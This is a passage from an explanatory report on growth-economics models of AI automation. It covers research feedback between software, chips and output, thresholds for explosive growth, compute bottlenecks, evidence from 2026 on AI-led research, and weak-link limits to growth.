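Their equations imply otherwise, because even if the next technology appears immediately, people still need time to turn it into a product, and the existing monopolist keeps earning profits until they succeed. If nobody did any research, a new monopoly would last forever, which would make research very attractive. As T approaches zero, the equation that sets the amount of research becomes the one from the ordinary model of creative destruction, which has no first stage. In that model, people keep doing research and growth is steady.

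To illustrate how large the effect might be, suppose the interest rate is 5 per cent, each innovation raises quality by half, and the population would complete one innovation every ten years if everyone did research. Suppose also that the exponent on the product's quantity in final output is one half. The share of people in research shown below is for the second stage.

| Average length of first stage | People in research | Average growth |
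|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 70% | 1.19% |
| 3.3 years | 48% | 1.67% |
| None | 40% | 1.62% |

Faster machines discourage human research in this example, and beyond some point they reduce growth slightly but do not end it. Growth fails to explode because every innovation still needs human work, which is more a limit on automation than a problem with profits.

Aghion and colleagues add that growth could become explosive again if machines could also do the second stage. They also argue that if speeding up the first stage costs money, firms will stop paying for it once human research dwindles away, so the extreme case might never arise.

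The wider point about profits holds despite the problem with this model. Trammell and Korinek note that many models of creative destruction already treat capital as the only input to research, as if machines did all of it. Growth in these models is still steady because short monopolies deter investment, so replacing human researchers with machines would change little in such an economy.

But the obstacle is then incentives, which governments and other funders could try to overcome by paying for research directly. Trammell considers an extreme version, in which automated researchers coordinate well enough to exploit the gains from dropping products. Growth could then become extremely fast even if the machines were no smarter or more numerous than human researchers were generations ago and could not build anything. Trammell thinks this is much less plausible than a limit on how fast research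 can go.

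## Feedback between software, chips and output

The models in the previous section treat technology as a single thing that improves at one rate. In practice, chips have improved far faster than technology in the economy as a whole. AI runs on software and chips, two of the fastest-improving technologies, and now does part of the research on both. Davidson and colleagues model an economy in which each technology has its own returns to research, and progress in one speeds up research in the others.

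### Two technologies that improve each other

Suppose AI does all the research on software and chips, and spending on computing never changes. The amount of research that AI can do, its labour, is then

X = S × H

S is software efficiency, or how much work the software gets out of a given amount of computing. H is the amount of computing a dollar buys. Doubling either doubles AI labour.

Suppose the returns to research, r, are 0.6 for both software and chips. If chips stopped improving, 1 per cent more AI labour would improve software by 0.6 per cent. That would add 0.6 per cent to AI labour, which would improve software by another 0.36 per cent, and so on. All the rounds together would improve software by only 1.5 per cent, so progress would fade. The same would happen to chips if software stopped improving.

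If software and chips can both improve, 1 per cent more AI labour makes each 0.6 per cent better, which adds about 1.2 per cent to AI labour. The next two rounds add 1.44 and 1.73 per cent. Growth now accelerates, although research on each technology has the same diminishing returns as before.

The two technologies need not help each other equally. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in software eventually improves software by a further a per cent and chips by c per cent, while a 1 per cent improvement in chips improves chips by b per cent and software by d per cent. If a and b are both below 1, growth explodes when

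cd > (1−a)(1−b)

The left side is the strength of the loop from one technology to the other and back. The right side depends on how far each technology falls short of sustaining its own growth. In the example, the left side is 0.36 and the right side is 0.16. Two technologies that don't contribute to their own improvement can still explode together if cd is above 1.

### Adding output

AI also raises output, and higher output pays for more computing. If the economy spends a fixed share of its output Y on computing, AI labour becomes

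X = S × H × Y

leaving out a constant. Twice the output buys twice the chips, which do twice the work.

In Davidson and colleagues' model, AI takes over part of the work in four areas: software research (automated share f_S), chip research (f_H), research for the rest of the economy (f_A) and production (f_Y). Each f is the fraction of labour's weight in the relevant equation that has passed from people to AI, so tasks that matter more count for more. People do the remaining work, and their number is constant.

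If AI does a fifth of the work in chip research, 1 per cent more AI labour adds 0.2 per cent to the research input, and chips eventually improve by r_H times that. In growth rates:

g_S = f_S r_S g_X

g_H = f_H r_H g_X

g_A = f_A r_A g_X

g_Y = g_A/(1−α) + f_Y g_X

The last line is Solow's equation for the growth of output, with f_Y g_X in place of growth in the workforce. Because X is the product of S, H and Y, its growth rate is g_S + g_H + g_Y. Adding up those lines shows that 1 per cent more AI labour eventually produces this many per cent more AI labour:

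f_Y + f_S r_S + f_H r_H + f_A r_A/(1−α)

Growth explodes if the total is above 1. If it is below 1, growth fades unless something outside the model, such as population, keeps growing.

Each term in the total is one route by which AI labour leads to more AI labour. The term for general research contains 1−α because better technology raises output, and some of that output is invested in ordinary machines, which raise output further. If software and chips did not improve, the condition would be α + b r > 1, the same as for partial automation in the previous section. Automating a share f_Y of the workers' part in production raises the weight of machines there from α to α + f_Y(1−α).

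### How much automation crosses the threshold

Davidson and colleagues take r_S to be about 1 and r_H to be 5. For the rest of the economy they use the familiar 0.32, and they set labour's share of income, 1−α, at 0.6. The total is then

f_Y + f_S + 5f_H + 0.53f_A

The table shows what each term contributes.

| Work that AI does | Production | Software | Chips | Other research | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
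| 13.3% of everything | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| 20% of chip research | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| All software research | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| All software research, 5% of the rest | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 1.33 |

Automating all software research and nothing else puts the economy exactly on the threshold, where software improves at a constant rate and any automation elsewhere makes growth accelerate. The other loops can make up for fairly weak returns to software research. Even if r_S were only 0.5, the economy would cross the threshold once AI did about 8 per cent of the work everywhere else.

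An earlier essay by the research organisation Forethought, *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, puts the odds that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at roughly 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production, where AI helps to build more chips. These odds are judgements, though the essay draws on mathematical work by Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden, two of the model's four authors.

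Chips account for two-thirds of the total when AI does 13 per cent of everything, so that result depends heavily on the value of 5 for r_H. This value fits the industry's history. By the figures from Bloom and colleagues given earlier, chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings. Each doubling of research effort therefore went with about five doublings of density. Chip research got harder, but only slightly with each doubling of density.

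The figure of 5 may be too high. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that Bloom and colleagues measure research by spending, which covers equipment as well as people. Adding researchers without adding equipment would achieve less than adding both.

Chip designers have also used computers to lay out circuits for decades. If this software already did a fifth of the work of chip research, the model would put chips past the threshold, yet their progress did not accelerate. The share may be smaller than a fifth, but even a small share would mean that some of the progress credited to researchers came from better computers. If computers did a tenth of the work throughout and improved as fast as chips, research input would have grown by 9.5 per cent a year instead of 6.7, and r_H would be about 3.6. If r_H were as low as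 2, AI would have to do 22 per cent of the work everywhere, instead of 13.

### A singularity in six years

Davidson and colleagues also simulate how fast growth would accelerate. If AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work everywhere else, output in their model becomes infinite within six years.

This is surprisingly soon for a total of only 1.33. In the previous section, an economy that was also past its threshold needed about 530 years, because its capital started out growing by 3 per cent a year. Software and chips start out growing much faster. The time to infinity is 1/(ε g0), where g0 is the initial growth rate and ε is the strength of the acceleration. If ε is 0.1, something that grows by 3 per cent a year at first takes 333 years. Software that doubles every 4.5 months at first grows by about 185 per cent a year and takes a little over five years.

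Most of the early acceleration would happen inside the AI industry. In the simulated case, 1 per cent more AI labour eventually improves software by 1 per cent and chips by 0.25 per cent, but raises output by less than 0.08 per cent. National accounts might therefore show little of the acceleration until quite late.

In two of the other simulations, the model reaches infinity after 9 and 16 years, but the paper's text and graph differ on which simulation takes 9 years. The graph shows the economy with more automation reaching infinity first, which must be right because more automation strengthens the feedback.

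These dates rest on several strong assumptions:

- Automation happens once, at the start. AI immediately does all software research and 5 per cent of everything else, and those shares never change. In reality they would probably rise gradually, which would delay the start, but they might go on to pass 5 per cent, which would bring the end closer.
- The economy invests a large part of its output. With less investment, computing power would grow more slowly from the beginning.
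- Research always gets the same shares of the available resources. Companies might instead move computing power to whichever research paid best, and reach the threshold sooner.

The model also assumes that gains feed back immediately. This is fairly reasonable for software, because a company can start using a better AI system almost immediately, but much less so for chips. Chan and colleagues note that hardware improvements usually depend on manufacturing and construction that take years. In the model, 5 per cent automation of chip research accounts for most of the margin above the threshold, so a slow response there would affect the date a lot. A fixed delay in every loop would also prevent the model from reaching infinity at a finite date, as Li and colleagues showed for their own model.

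Davidson and colleagues extend the model to essential tasks, and find that growth can still explode if automation advances fast enough.

### Returns to software research

The estimate that r_S is about 1 comes from chess engines. Their strength is easy to measure, because they can play each other thousands of times, and the record goes back decades. But developers can test a change to a chess engine cheaply, whereas testing a new way of training a large language model may require experiments on thousands of expensive chips. Chess engines also do no research, so we cannot infer from their playing strength how much work a better AI model could do.

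Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, compare the number of papers published in a field of AI with how quickly its software became more efficient, meaning that training a model of a given quality took less computing power. According to Chan and colleagues, Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r are between 1.2 and 1.9 for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models.

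For language models, the 90 per cent credible interval runs from about 1.1 to 3.2. The intervals for the other two fields start at 0.7 and 0.4. On this evidence, r is more likely to be above 1 than below it, but values below 1 remain plausible.

Chan and colleagues calculate what such values would imply if AI did all AI research and nothing else held it back. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's estimates gives an exponent on research effort, λ, of 1.40. The exponent for rising difficulty, β (1−φ in this report's notation), is 1.01. Each time AI software doubled, its growth rate would then rise by 31 per cent. After about 17 months the growth rate would be ten times today's, and a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

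The 17-month figure depends on more than r, which is about 1.4 here. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, whereas growth economists usually take λ to be at most 1. If λ and β were both half as large, r would be the same but the tenfold rise would take about 32 months, so data that determine r precisely can still leave the speed of an explosion very uncertain.

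Paper counts are a poor measure of research. For example, language models commonly use residual connections, a technique that came largely from computer vision, but a count of papers about language leaves out the work behind it. Ho and Whitfill therefore try a measure based on computing spending and staff numbers at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. They put annual growth at 1.3 for computing, 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for software efficiency. These are continuous rates, so 1.1 means efficiency triples in a year. If computing has two-thirds of the weight, research input grows at 1.15. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of 0.96, slightly below the threshold.

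This measure leaves out academic research, which probably grew more slowly than OpenAI. Including it would raise r. But computing power grew rapidly throughout these years, and some methods work well only at large scale. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which improves large training runs much more than small ones. Some of the progress credited to better software may therefore have needed bigger computers. If so, r would be lower in an explosion limited to existing computers.

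It is also unclear what S should measure. The estimates are based on the computing needed to train a model, but the size of an AI workforce depends on the computing needed to run it. Nobody knows whether the returns to research are the same for both.

Adding more AI workers also differs from making them more capable. Ho and Whitfill say that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably change little. Ord says that a model of rising efficiency describes a "labour explosion" and does not model an actual intelligence explosion. He treats such a model as a rough lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent whenever that brought larger gains. Ho and Whitfill are less sure that leaving out intelligence leads to an underestimate. Greater intelligence might be far more valuable than greater numbers, which would raise r, but intelligence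 has plausibly also grown more slowly than efficiency, which would lower it.

### Experiments and computing power

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. In a software-only explosion, the number of AI researchers multiplies while the supply of chips hardly changes, so each researcher has less computing power for experiments.

How much this matters depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power. Ho and Whitfill first take the Cobb–Douglas case, where σ is 1:

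research input = (researchers)^(1/3) × (computing)^(2/3)

The exponent of two-thirds is their guess at computing's share of research spending, which they think lies between 0.59 and 0.75. With computing fixed, doubling the number of researchers raises research input by only 26 per cent. The returns that matter for a software-only explosion are then a third of the original estimates, so the range of 1.2 to 1.9 falls to between 0.4 and 0.6, well below 1.

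Estimates differ on how strongly progress depends on researchers. The formula above gives researchers an exponent of one third, so researchers who worked eight times as fast would double the pace of progress. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it had observed among its own staff. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as a gain of about fortyfold, but guesses that fivefold would be enough. The exponent would be about 0.19 if Anthropic is right and 0.43 if Redwood Research is. These figures lie on either side of one third, but they are guesses, and both are far below 1.

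The feedback model can allow for this, because better chips and higher output supply more computing for experiments. With r_S at 1 and AI doing all the software research, the equation for software becomes

g_S = ⅓g_X + ⅔(g_H + g_Y)

Since g_H + g_Y equals g_X − g_S, this simplifies to g_S = 0.6g_X. Automating software research then adds 0.6 to the total instead of 1. With 5 per cent automation elsewhere, the total is 0.93, and the explosion within six years disappears. Raising automation elsewhere to a little over 6 per cent brings the total back to 1 and restores the explosion.

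The same change makes an explosion easier when AI does only a small part of every job. Extra computing lets human researchers run more experiments, so software benefits from better chips even before AI does any research. The automation needed across the whole economy for an explosion falls from 13 per cent to about 9 per cent. Experiments therefore make software less able to drive growth by itself, but link it more closely to chips and output.

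This changes if σ is below 1, because computing power then sets a ceiling on the speed of research. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives an example with σ at about 0.83 and computing power fixed. An unlimited number of AI researchers of unlimited ability would then speed up software progress about 30 times, so a year's progress would take 12 days, but progress would slow again as ideas got harder to find. The ceiling is very sensitive to σ. With equal weights on researchers and computing, it is a factor of 32 when σ is 0.83 and a factor of 2 when σ is 0.5. The essay quotes the research group Epoch AI as saying that it knows of no good estimate of how strongly the two inputs depend on each other.

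Whether software alone could produce an explosion may depend on how well small experiments predict large ones. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that it could not if the computing needed for experiments grows in proportion to the largest training runs. Computing power is much less of a constraint if researchers can test ideas on small models and extrapolate. They already do this successfully with very small models in some cases, but small experiments may be a poor guide to what works at the largest scales.

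Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to find out, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover. They would also test whether methods that work in small training runs keep working in larger ones. But a test at the largest scale costs as much as training a leading model, which few organisations can afford.

### Evidence from late 2026

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how fast their models improve and how much of the work AI does. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released a record of the company's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that progress on this measure is key to understanding advances in AI.

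The record covers 13 models since 2022, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fit two straight lines to the record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, published by the evaluation group METR. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

AI doing more of the research is one possible cause, but gw (2026), in the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform*, suggests a more ordinary one. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research bearing fruit at once. If OpenAI fixed its problems, applied two years of ordinary human research and then caught up on computing power, the loss would drop quickly without any feedback from AI. gw does not insist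 on this explanation but treats it as the default hypothesis.

The seven is not an estimate of r under either explanation. Estimating r requires dividing the improvement in software by the growth in research input, which the loss record does not include. The record also combines the effects of better software with those of bigger computers and more data, and a given fall in loss does not correspond to a known increase in useful work. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that pretraining loss leaves out this stage entirely.

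Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a figure closer to f. The company estimates that Claude led about 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from general instructions while people supervised.

According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude then studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated AI's role in it on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy, but it was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of it.

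The 0.26 figure is a different quantity from f_S, which is the weight of automated work in producing better software. In the model, doubling AI labour doubles the input to that work. If people must still supervise a task, their time may limit how much more of it AI can do. Tasks also differ in importance, and a company that automates a quarter of its tasks may have automated the easiest quarter. Claude's ratings of its own work could be too high or too low. The figure also describes only one company's work on AI, so it doesn't measure f_H, the most important share in the model. Even if f_S were 0.26, reaching the threshold would require another 11 per cent of automation everywhere else.

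The speed of the change is harder to dismiss, because the share, measured by the same method, rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months. Davidson and colleagues hold the automated shares fixed in their simulation, but fixed shares describe software research poorly if anything like this rate continues.

Researchers could also test one of the harder parts of the job directly by asking a model to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently found and the model had not seen. This would measure ability on a single problem, not the share of research AI does, since a model could fail the test while doing most of a laboratory's daily work. The test would measure r only if researchers also varied the amount of research to see how progress responded. If models failed, the work AI has taken over so far might not include finding important new methods, which would be compatible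 with Anthropic's 26 per cent.

Evidence on r itself would have to connect research input to progress. METR (2026) considers this link the most uncertain part of current growth models, specifically how much AI speeds up the discovery of better algorithms as it becomes more capable. METR was commenting on a paper that two of its researchers wrote with seven other economists. It calls the paper's estimates "very loose", but does not think the evidence for any particular bottleneck is strong enough to rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

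The companies probably have much of the missing information. Chan and colleagues say that better estimates of r require data on how companies divide their research spending between people, computing for experiments, and computing to run AI researchers. METR had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help competitors. METR and Anthropic's own researchers, who could see this evidence, were still very unsure how to interpret it.

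## Essential tasks that machines do not yet do

Most of the thresholds for explosive growth given so far assume that σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 1. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and the work that only people can do may hold back the whole economy, however many machines it builds. For example, a hospital with unlimited free diagnoses can treat only as many patients as its nurses can look after.

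### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that a string quartet takes four musicians as long to play as it did in Beethoven's time. Factory workers have become many times more productive since Beethoven's day, and their wages have risen too. Musicians could take other jobs, so orchestras also have to pay them more, and concerts get steadily more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Haircuts, teaching and nursing become more expensive for the same reason. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

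An essential task that still needs workers slows growth as well as raising prices. Suppose 100 workers make shirts and cut hair, each worker can produce one shirt or one haircut an hour, and people always want equal numbers of both. Fifty workers do each job, so the economy produces 50 shirts and 50 haircuts an hour. If shirt-making becomes ten times as productive, about 9 workers can make 91 shirts an hour while the other 91 cut hair. If shirts need no workers at all, output doubles to 100 of each, and it can't rise further until somebody finds a faster way to cut hair.

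Growth slows long before output reaches that ceiling. If shirt-making becomes 7 per cent more productive each year, output grows by 3.5 per cent a year at first. After 33 years, when 91 workers are cutting hair, output grows by only 0.6 per cent a year. The example sets σ at zero, but output has such a ceiling whenever σ is below 1.

Computers seem to have followed the same pattern as the shirts. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but Jones and Tonetti find that the share of US business income earned by computers and other information technology has fallen from about 4.3 per cent in 2000 to 3.0 per cent. The price of computing fell faster than its use grew, as they would expect if σ is below 1. Before that, in the late 1990s, the share had risen from 3.7 per cent. In their model, the share rises when computers take on new tasks and falls when they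 get better at tasks they already do.

### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti call essential tasks weak links. Michael Kremer named his similar theory after the O-rings, the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

In the model, total output Y combines the output of every task, Y_i:

Y = [sum of Y_i^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

If σ is 0.5, this becomes 1/Y = 1/Y_1 + 1/Y_2 + …, with one term for each task. A task with very high output adds almost nothing to the right-hand side, so the tasks with low output largely determine Y. If every task but one had infinite output, Y would equal the output of that one task.

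Within a single task, machines and people are perfect substitutes, and firms use whichever is cheaper. A computer can therefore replace people completely at one task while people remain essential at another. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of inverting a matrix, which computers do very quickly, although people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

Nobody has directly measured σ between tasks. Jones and Tonetti infer it from studies of capital and labour as a whole, where estimates of the elasticity between the two range from 0.3 to 0.7. Firms can respond to a shortage of workers by automating more tasks, which makes capital and labour easier to substitute than the tasks themselves. These estimates are therefore upper limits for σ.

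The authors changed their value from 0.5 in January 2026 to 0.3 in version 0.4 of the paper, from March. They now use 0.2, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a July blog post that criticises the paper.

### Steady growth while automation continues

Weak links can explain how machines keep taking over work without speeding up growth. Let β be the share of tasks that machines do, and suppose that people are equally good at all the remaining tasks. With L workers, each remaining task gets L/(1−β) of them. If machines did their own tasks in unlimited quantities, the production function would give

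Y_max = L/(1−β)^(1/(1−σ))

Automation raises this ceiling by removing weak links and by freeing workers to strengthen the others. If machines take over a constant fraction x of the remaining human tasks every year, the ceiling rises at the rate x/(1−σ). With σ at 0.5, automating 1 per cent of the remaining tasks a year produces growth of 2 per cent a year.

Aghion and colleagues simulated an economy of this kind. Machines end up doing almost everything, yet growth settles at a constant rate and capital's share of income levels off well below 100 per cent. Automating new tasks raises capital's share, but this is offset by the growing supply of machines, which makes their work cheaper. This second effect is Baumol's cost disease in reverse.

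Suppose σ is 0.5, each machine does one unit of its task a year, the economy invests 21 per cent of its output, and 5 per cent of its machines wear out each year. With 2 per cent annual growth, capital settles at three times annual output and earns a third of all income. If people start with half the tasks, they have 18 per cent left after a century and 7 per cent after two. They still earn about two-thirds of all income in the long run, because the few tasks they still do are in such short supply.

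This avoids a problem with Zeira's model, in which automation always raises capital's share of income. Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu have since shown that growth can also be steady even when automation is far from complete, if machines keep getting better at the tasks they already do.

The two effects need not cancel out. In Farboodi, Koh and Xia's *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines improve by learning from data, and the spread of automation outweighs the Baumol effect, so capital's share grows. The US figures are compatible with either account. Jones and Tonetti put capital's share of private business income at 35 per cent in 1950, 33 per cent in 2000 and 42 per cent in 2023.

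### If some tasks became infinitely productive

Weak links also limit what AI could add by becoming extremely good at a fixed set of tasks. In the production function above, a task's share of total costs equals its share of the sum in brackets. Suppose a group of tasks with a cost share of s becomes infinitely productive and nothing else changes. The exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so that group's part of the sum falls to zero, and the sum shrinks to 1−s times its original size. Raising this to the power σ/(σ−1) shows that output is multiplied by

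(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The table gives the result for several values of s and σ.

| Share of costs, s | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Software makes up about 2 per cent of US output, so if σ is 0.5, unlimited free software would make the country only 2 per cent richer. Jones and Tonetti then assume that half of all pay goes to cognitive work, which makes its share of the economy about a third. Infinite productivity in that work would raise output by 19 per cent if σ is 0.3 (they give 18). Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports Jones's estimate that AI replacing half of all inputs would also raise output by 19 per cent, which matches the formula if σ is 0.2.

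Results this small depend heavily on σ. With σ at 0.5, the gain from cognitive work is 50 per cent. If that gain came over ten years, it would add about 4 percentage points a year to growth during those years and nothing afterwards.

The formula also treats displaced workers as idle. If AI did all cognitive work, the people who used to do it could become nurses or electricians. Suppose this doubled the labour available for the remaining human tasks, and the newcomers were as productive as the existing workers. With σ at 0.3, output would then rise by 48 per cent instead of 19. Retraining would take time, and many former office workers would not be good electricians, so the real figure might be between the two.

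A more serious problem is that the formula leaves out research. Unlimited cognitive work would include unlimited scientific thinking, some of which would go into automating the tasks that still need people. Jones and Tonetti treat the formula as a first step toward a model that includes this effect.

### How much past growth came from automation

To choose realistic numbers for that model, Jones and Tonetti first estimate how much automation contributed to US growth between 1950 and 2023. They reason that a firm switches from a worker to a machine when the machine becomes just as cheap as the worker, so the switch brings no immediate gain. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps getting better while the worker improves slowly if at all.

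Total factor productivity (TFP), the growth left over after counting extra capital and labour, can therefore be split in two:

TFP growth = b + s_K × (m − p)

Here b covers people getting better at their tasks and any other general improvement, m and p are the rates at which machines and people improve, and s_K is capital's share of income. The contribution of machines depends on how much faster they improve than people and on how much of the economy they affect.

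In version 0.4's calculation for private business, the effective productivity of labour grew by 2.3 per cent a year, and machines took over 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. With σ at 0.3, this automation alone raises effective labour productivity by 1.7/0.7, or 2.4 per cent, because workers concentrate on fewer tasks, which leaves −0.1 per cent for b. TFP grew by 1.2 per cent a year and capital's share averaged 0.35, so machines must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

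Jones and Tonetti present this as a minimum. It assumes that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. They defend the assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as chess, are often easy for machines, while walking and handling objects are easy for people but often hard for machines.

No official statistics record the share of tasks that machines do. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 or more tasks that each sector has needed since 1950, and then judge how far firms had automated each one at various dates. For private business, the estimated automated share was 33 per cent in 1950, 55 per cent in 1975, 72 per cent in 2000 and 81 per cent in 2023. Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times to check its consistency.

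They then ask what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast since 1950 but had taken on no new tasks. The tasks machines already did would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen from 42 per cent to almost nothing, and further improvements in machines would have hardly mattered. TFP growth would have been 1.0 percentage point a year lower, a reduction of 87 per cent.

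The table shows how the result changes with σ. A loss above 100 per cent means that TFP would have fallen.

| Sector | Automation frozen in | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950 | 57% | 87% | 134% |
| Agriculture | 1950 | 22% | 28% | 39% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987 | 48% | 57% | 74% |
| Retail trade | 1987 | 37% | 50% | 73% |
| Software | 1987 | 25% | 50% | 95% |
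| Computers | 1987 | 14% | 20% | 30% |

Automation accounted for around half of past growth, according to a February 2026 talk summarised in Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026).

The estimate depends even more on ChatGPT's answers than on σ. If the true automation rate was half as high, machines would only need to have improved 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people, and b could account for 1.1 of the 1.2 percentage points of TFP growth. The method would then no longer show that automation mattered much. An error that large is possible because the rate depends on how a task list divides up work. For example, counting teaching as ten tasks instead of one changes the share of tasks that people still do.

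The comparison also assumes that engineers would have kept improving machines at the same pace even if nobody could put them to new uses. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that research effort would probably have shifted. Growth still probably depended on bringing machines into new kinds of work, since weak links soon limit the gains from improving machines in old uses.

### Two projections

In Jones and Tonetti's model of the future, new ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks. The economy spends a fixed share of output on research, so when automation raises output, it also funds more research and leads to more ideas. They set returns to research (r) at one third, close to the familiar 0.32.

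In one projection, the pattern of private business since 1950 continues, and in the other, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have. The figures are from version 0.4.

| | Private business | Computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people, a year | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth in income per person at the start (2020) | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
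| Index of increasing returns | 0.95 | 2.06 |

If the pattern of private business continues, income per person in 2060 is only 13 per cent higher than it would have been at a constant growth rate. To produce that gain, growth would have to rise steadily from 2 per cent to about 2.6 per cent by 2060, which is slightly faster than a rise to 2.5 per cent by 2075. Both accelerations are slow enough that economists might take decades to notice them.

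If all machines improve as computers have, income becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. This date is based on the faster improvement starting in 2020. If it started later, income would become infinite about 40 years after the start.

The May 2026 slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* give somewhat higher figures. According to Bayesian Investor, growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040 in the computer scenario, which Jones now calls "Moore's Law everywhere". In the scenario where history continues, growth is about a tenth of a percentage point higher than in version 0.4.

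The index of increasing returns measures the strength of the feedback from ideas to output and back to ideas. It applies when the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero but never quite gets there, and capital's share of income settles at a constant level s_K:

index = r × [p + m × s_K/(1−s_K)]

In this formula, p and m are the percentage improvements in people and machines from 1 per cent more ideas. For private business, p is 0.5, m is 4.13 and s_K is about 36 per cent. Counting the tasks that machines take over and the extra investment, 1 per cent more ideas eventually raises output per person by about 2.85 per cent. Each extra 1 per cent of output funds enough research to add a third of 1 per cent to ideas. The product of these two effects is 0.95, so each round of feedback is slightly weaker than the last. In the computer scenario, m is 9.96 and each round is about twice as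 strong as the last.

An index below 1 rules out an explosion but not very fast growth. If population grows at a rate n, income per person eventually grows at

index × n/(1 − index)

With n at 1 per cent and an index of 0.95, growth eventually reaches 19 per cent a year, but this takes far longer than a century.

The gap between 0.95 and 1 is too small to support a strong conclusion. If capital's share settled at 38 per cent instead of 36, the index would reach 1. The actual share in 2023 was 42 per cent. If r were 0.6, the higher estimate from Ekerdt and Wu, with everything else unchanged, the index would be about 1.7. The January slides, *Past Automation and Future AI*, put the index at 1.40.

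But crossing the threshold made little difference to the near future. In the January draft, with an index of 1.40, Jones and Tonetti found that faster growth would add only 4 per cent to output by 2040 and 19 per cent by 2060. Their rough formula for the time until output becomes infinite, 1/(ε g0) with ε equal to the index minus 1, gave 178 years. For several decades, growth depends mainly on how fast machines are improving and taking over tasks now.

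### How fast automation has to be

AI software and chips might improve explosively while much of the economy still depends on people. Thomas Houlden, who co-authored the feedback model in the previous section, examines in a note how long explosive growth in a single input can keep total output growing explosively. When σ is below 1, this depends on how quickly that input's share of costs falls, because a 1 per cent increase in an input raises output by 1 per cent multiplied by the input's share of costs.

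If an input starts with a third of all costs and σ is 0.3, doubling the input raises output by 14 per cent and cuts the input's share of costs to 9 per cent. A tenfold increase raises output by almost the full 19 per cent that an infinite amount would bring. If σ is 0.9, a tenfold increase doubles output and leaves the input with 28 per cent of costs, and further increases can eventually raise output to 38 times its starting level. If weak links constrain output as strongly as Jones and Tonetti assume, an explosion confined to AI would almost immediately stop raising total output noticeably.

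As *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) notes in summarising Davidson and colleagues, output can still explode if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. The ceiling Y_max gives a simple version of the condition. If the number of workers and their skills stay the same, output can keep growing at a rate g only if

x ≥ (1−σ)g

where x is again the fraction of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. With σ at 0.3, people's share of tasks must fall by 38 per cent every time output doubles. The table shows the automation rate that each growth rate requires.

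| Output growth a year | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 1.4% | 1% |
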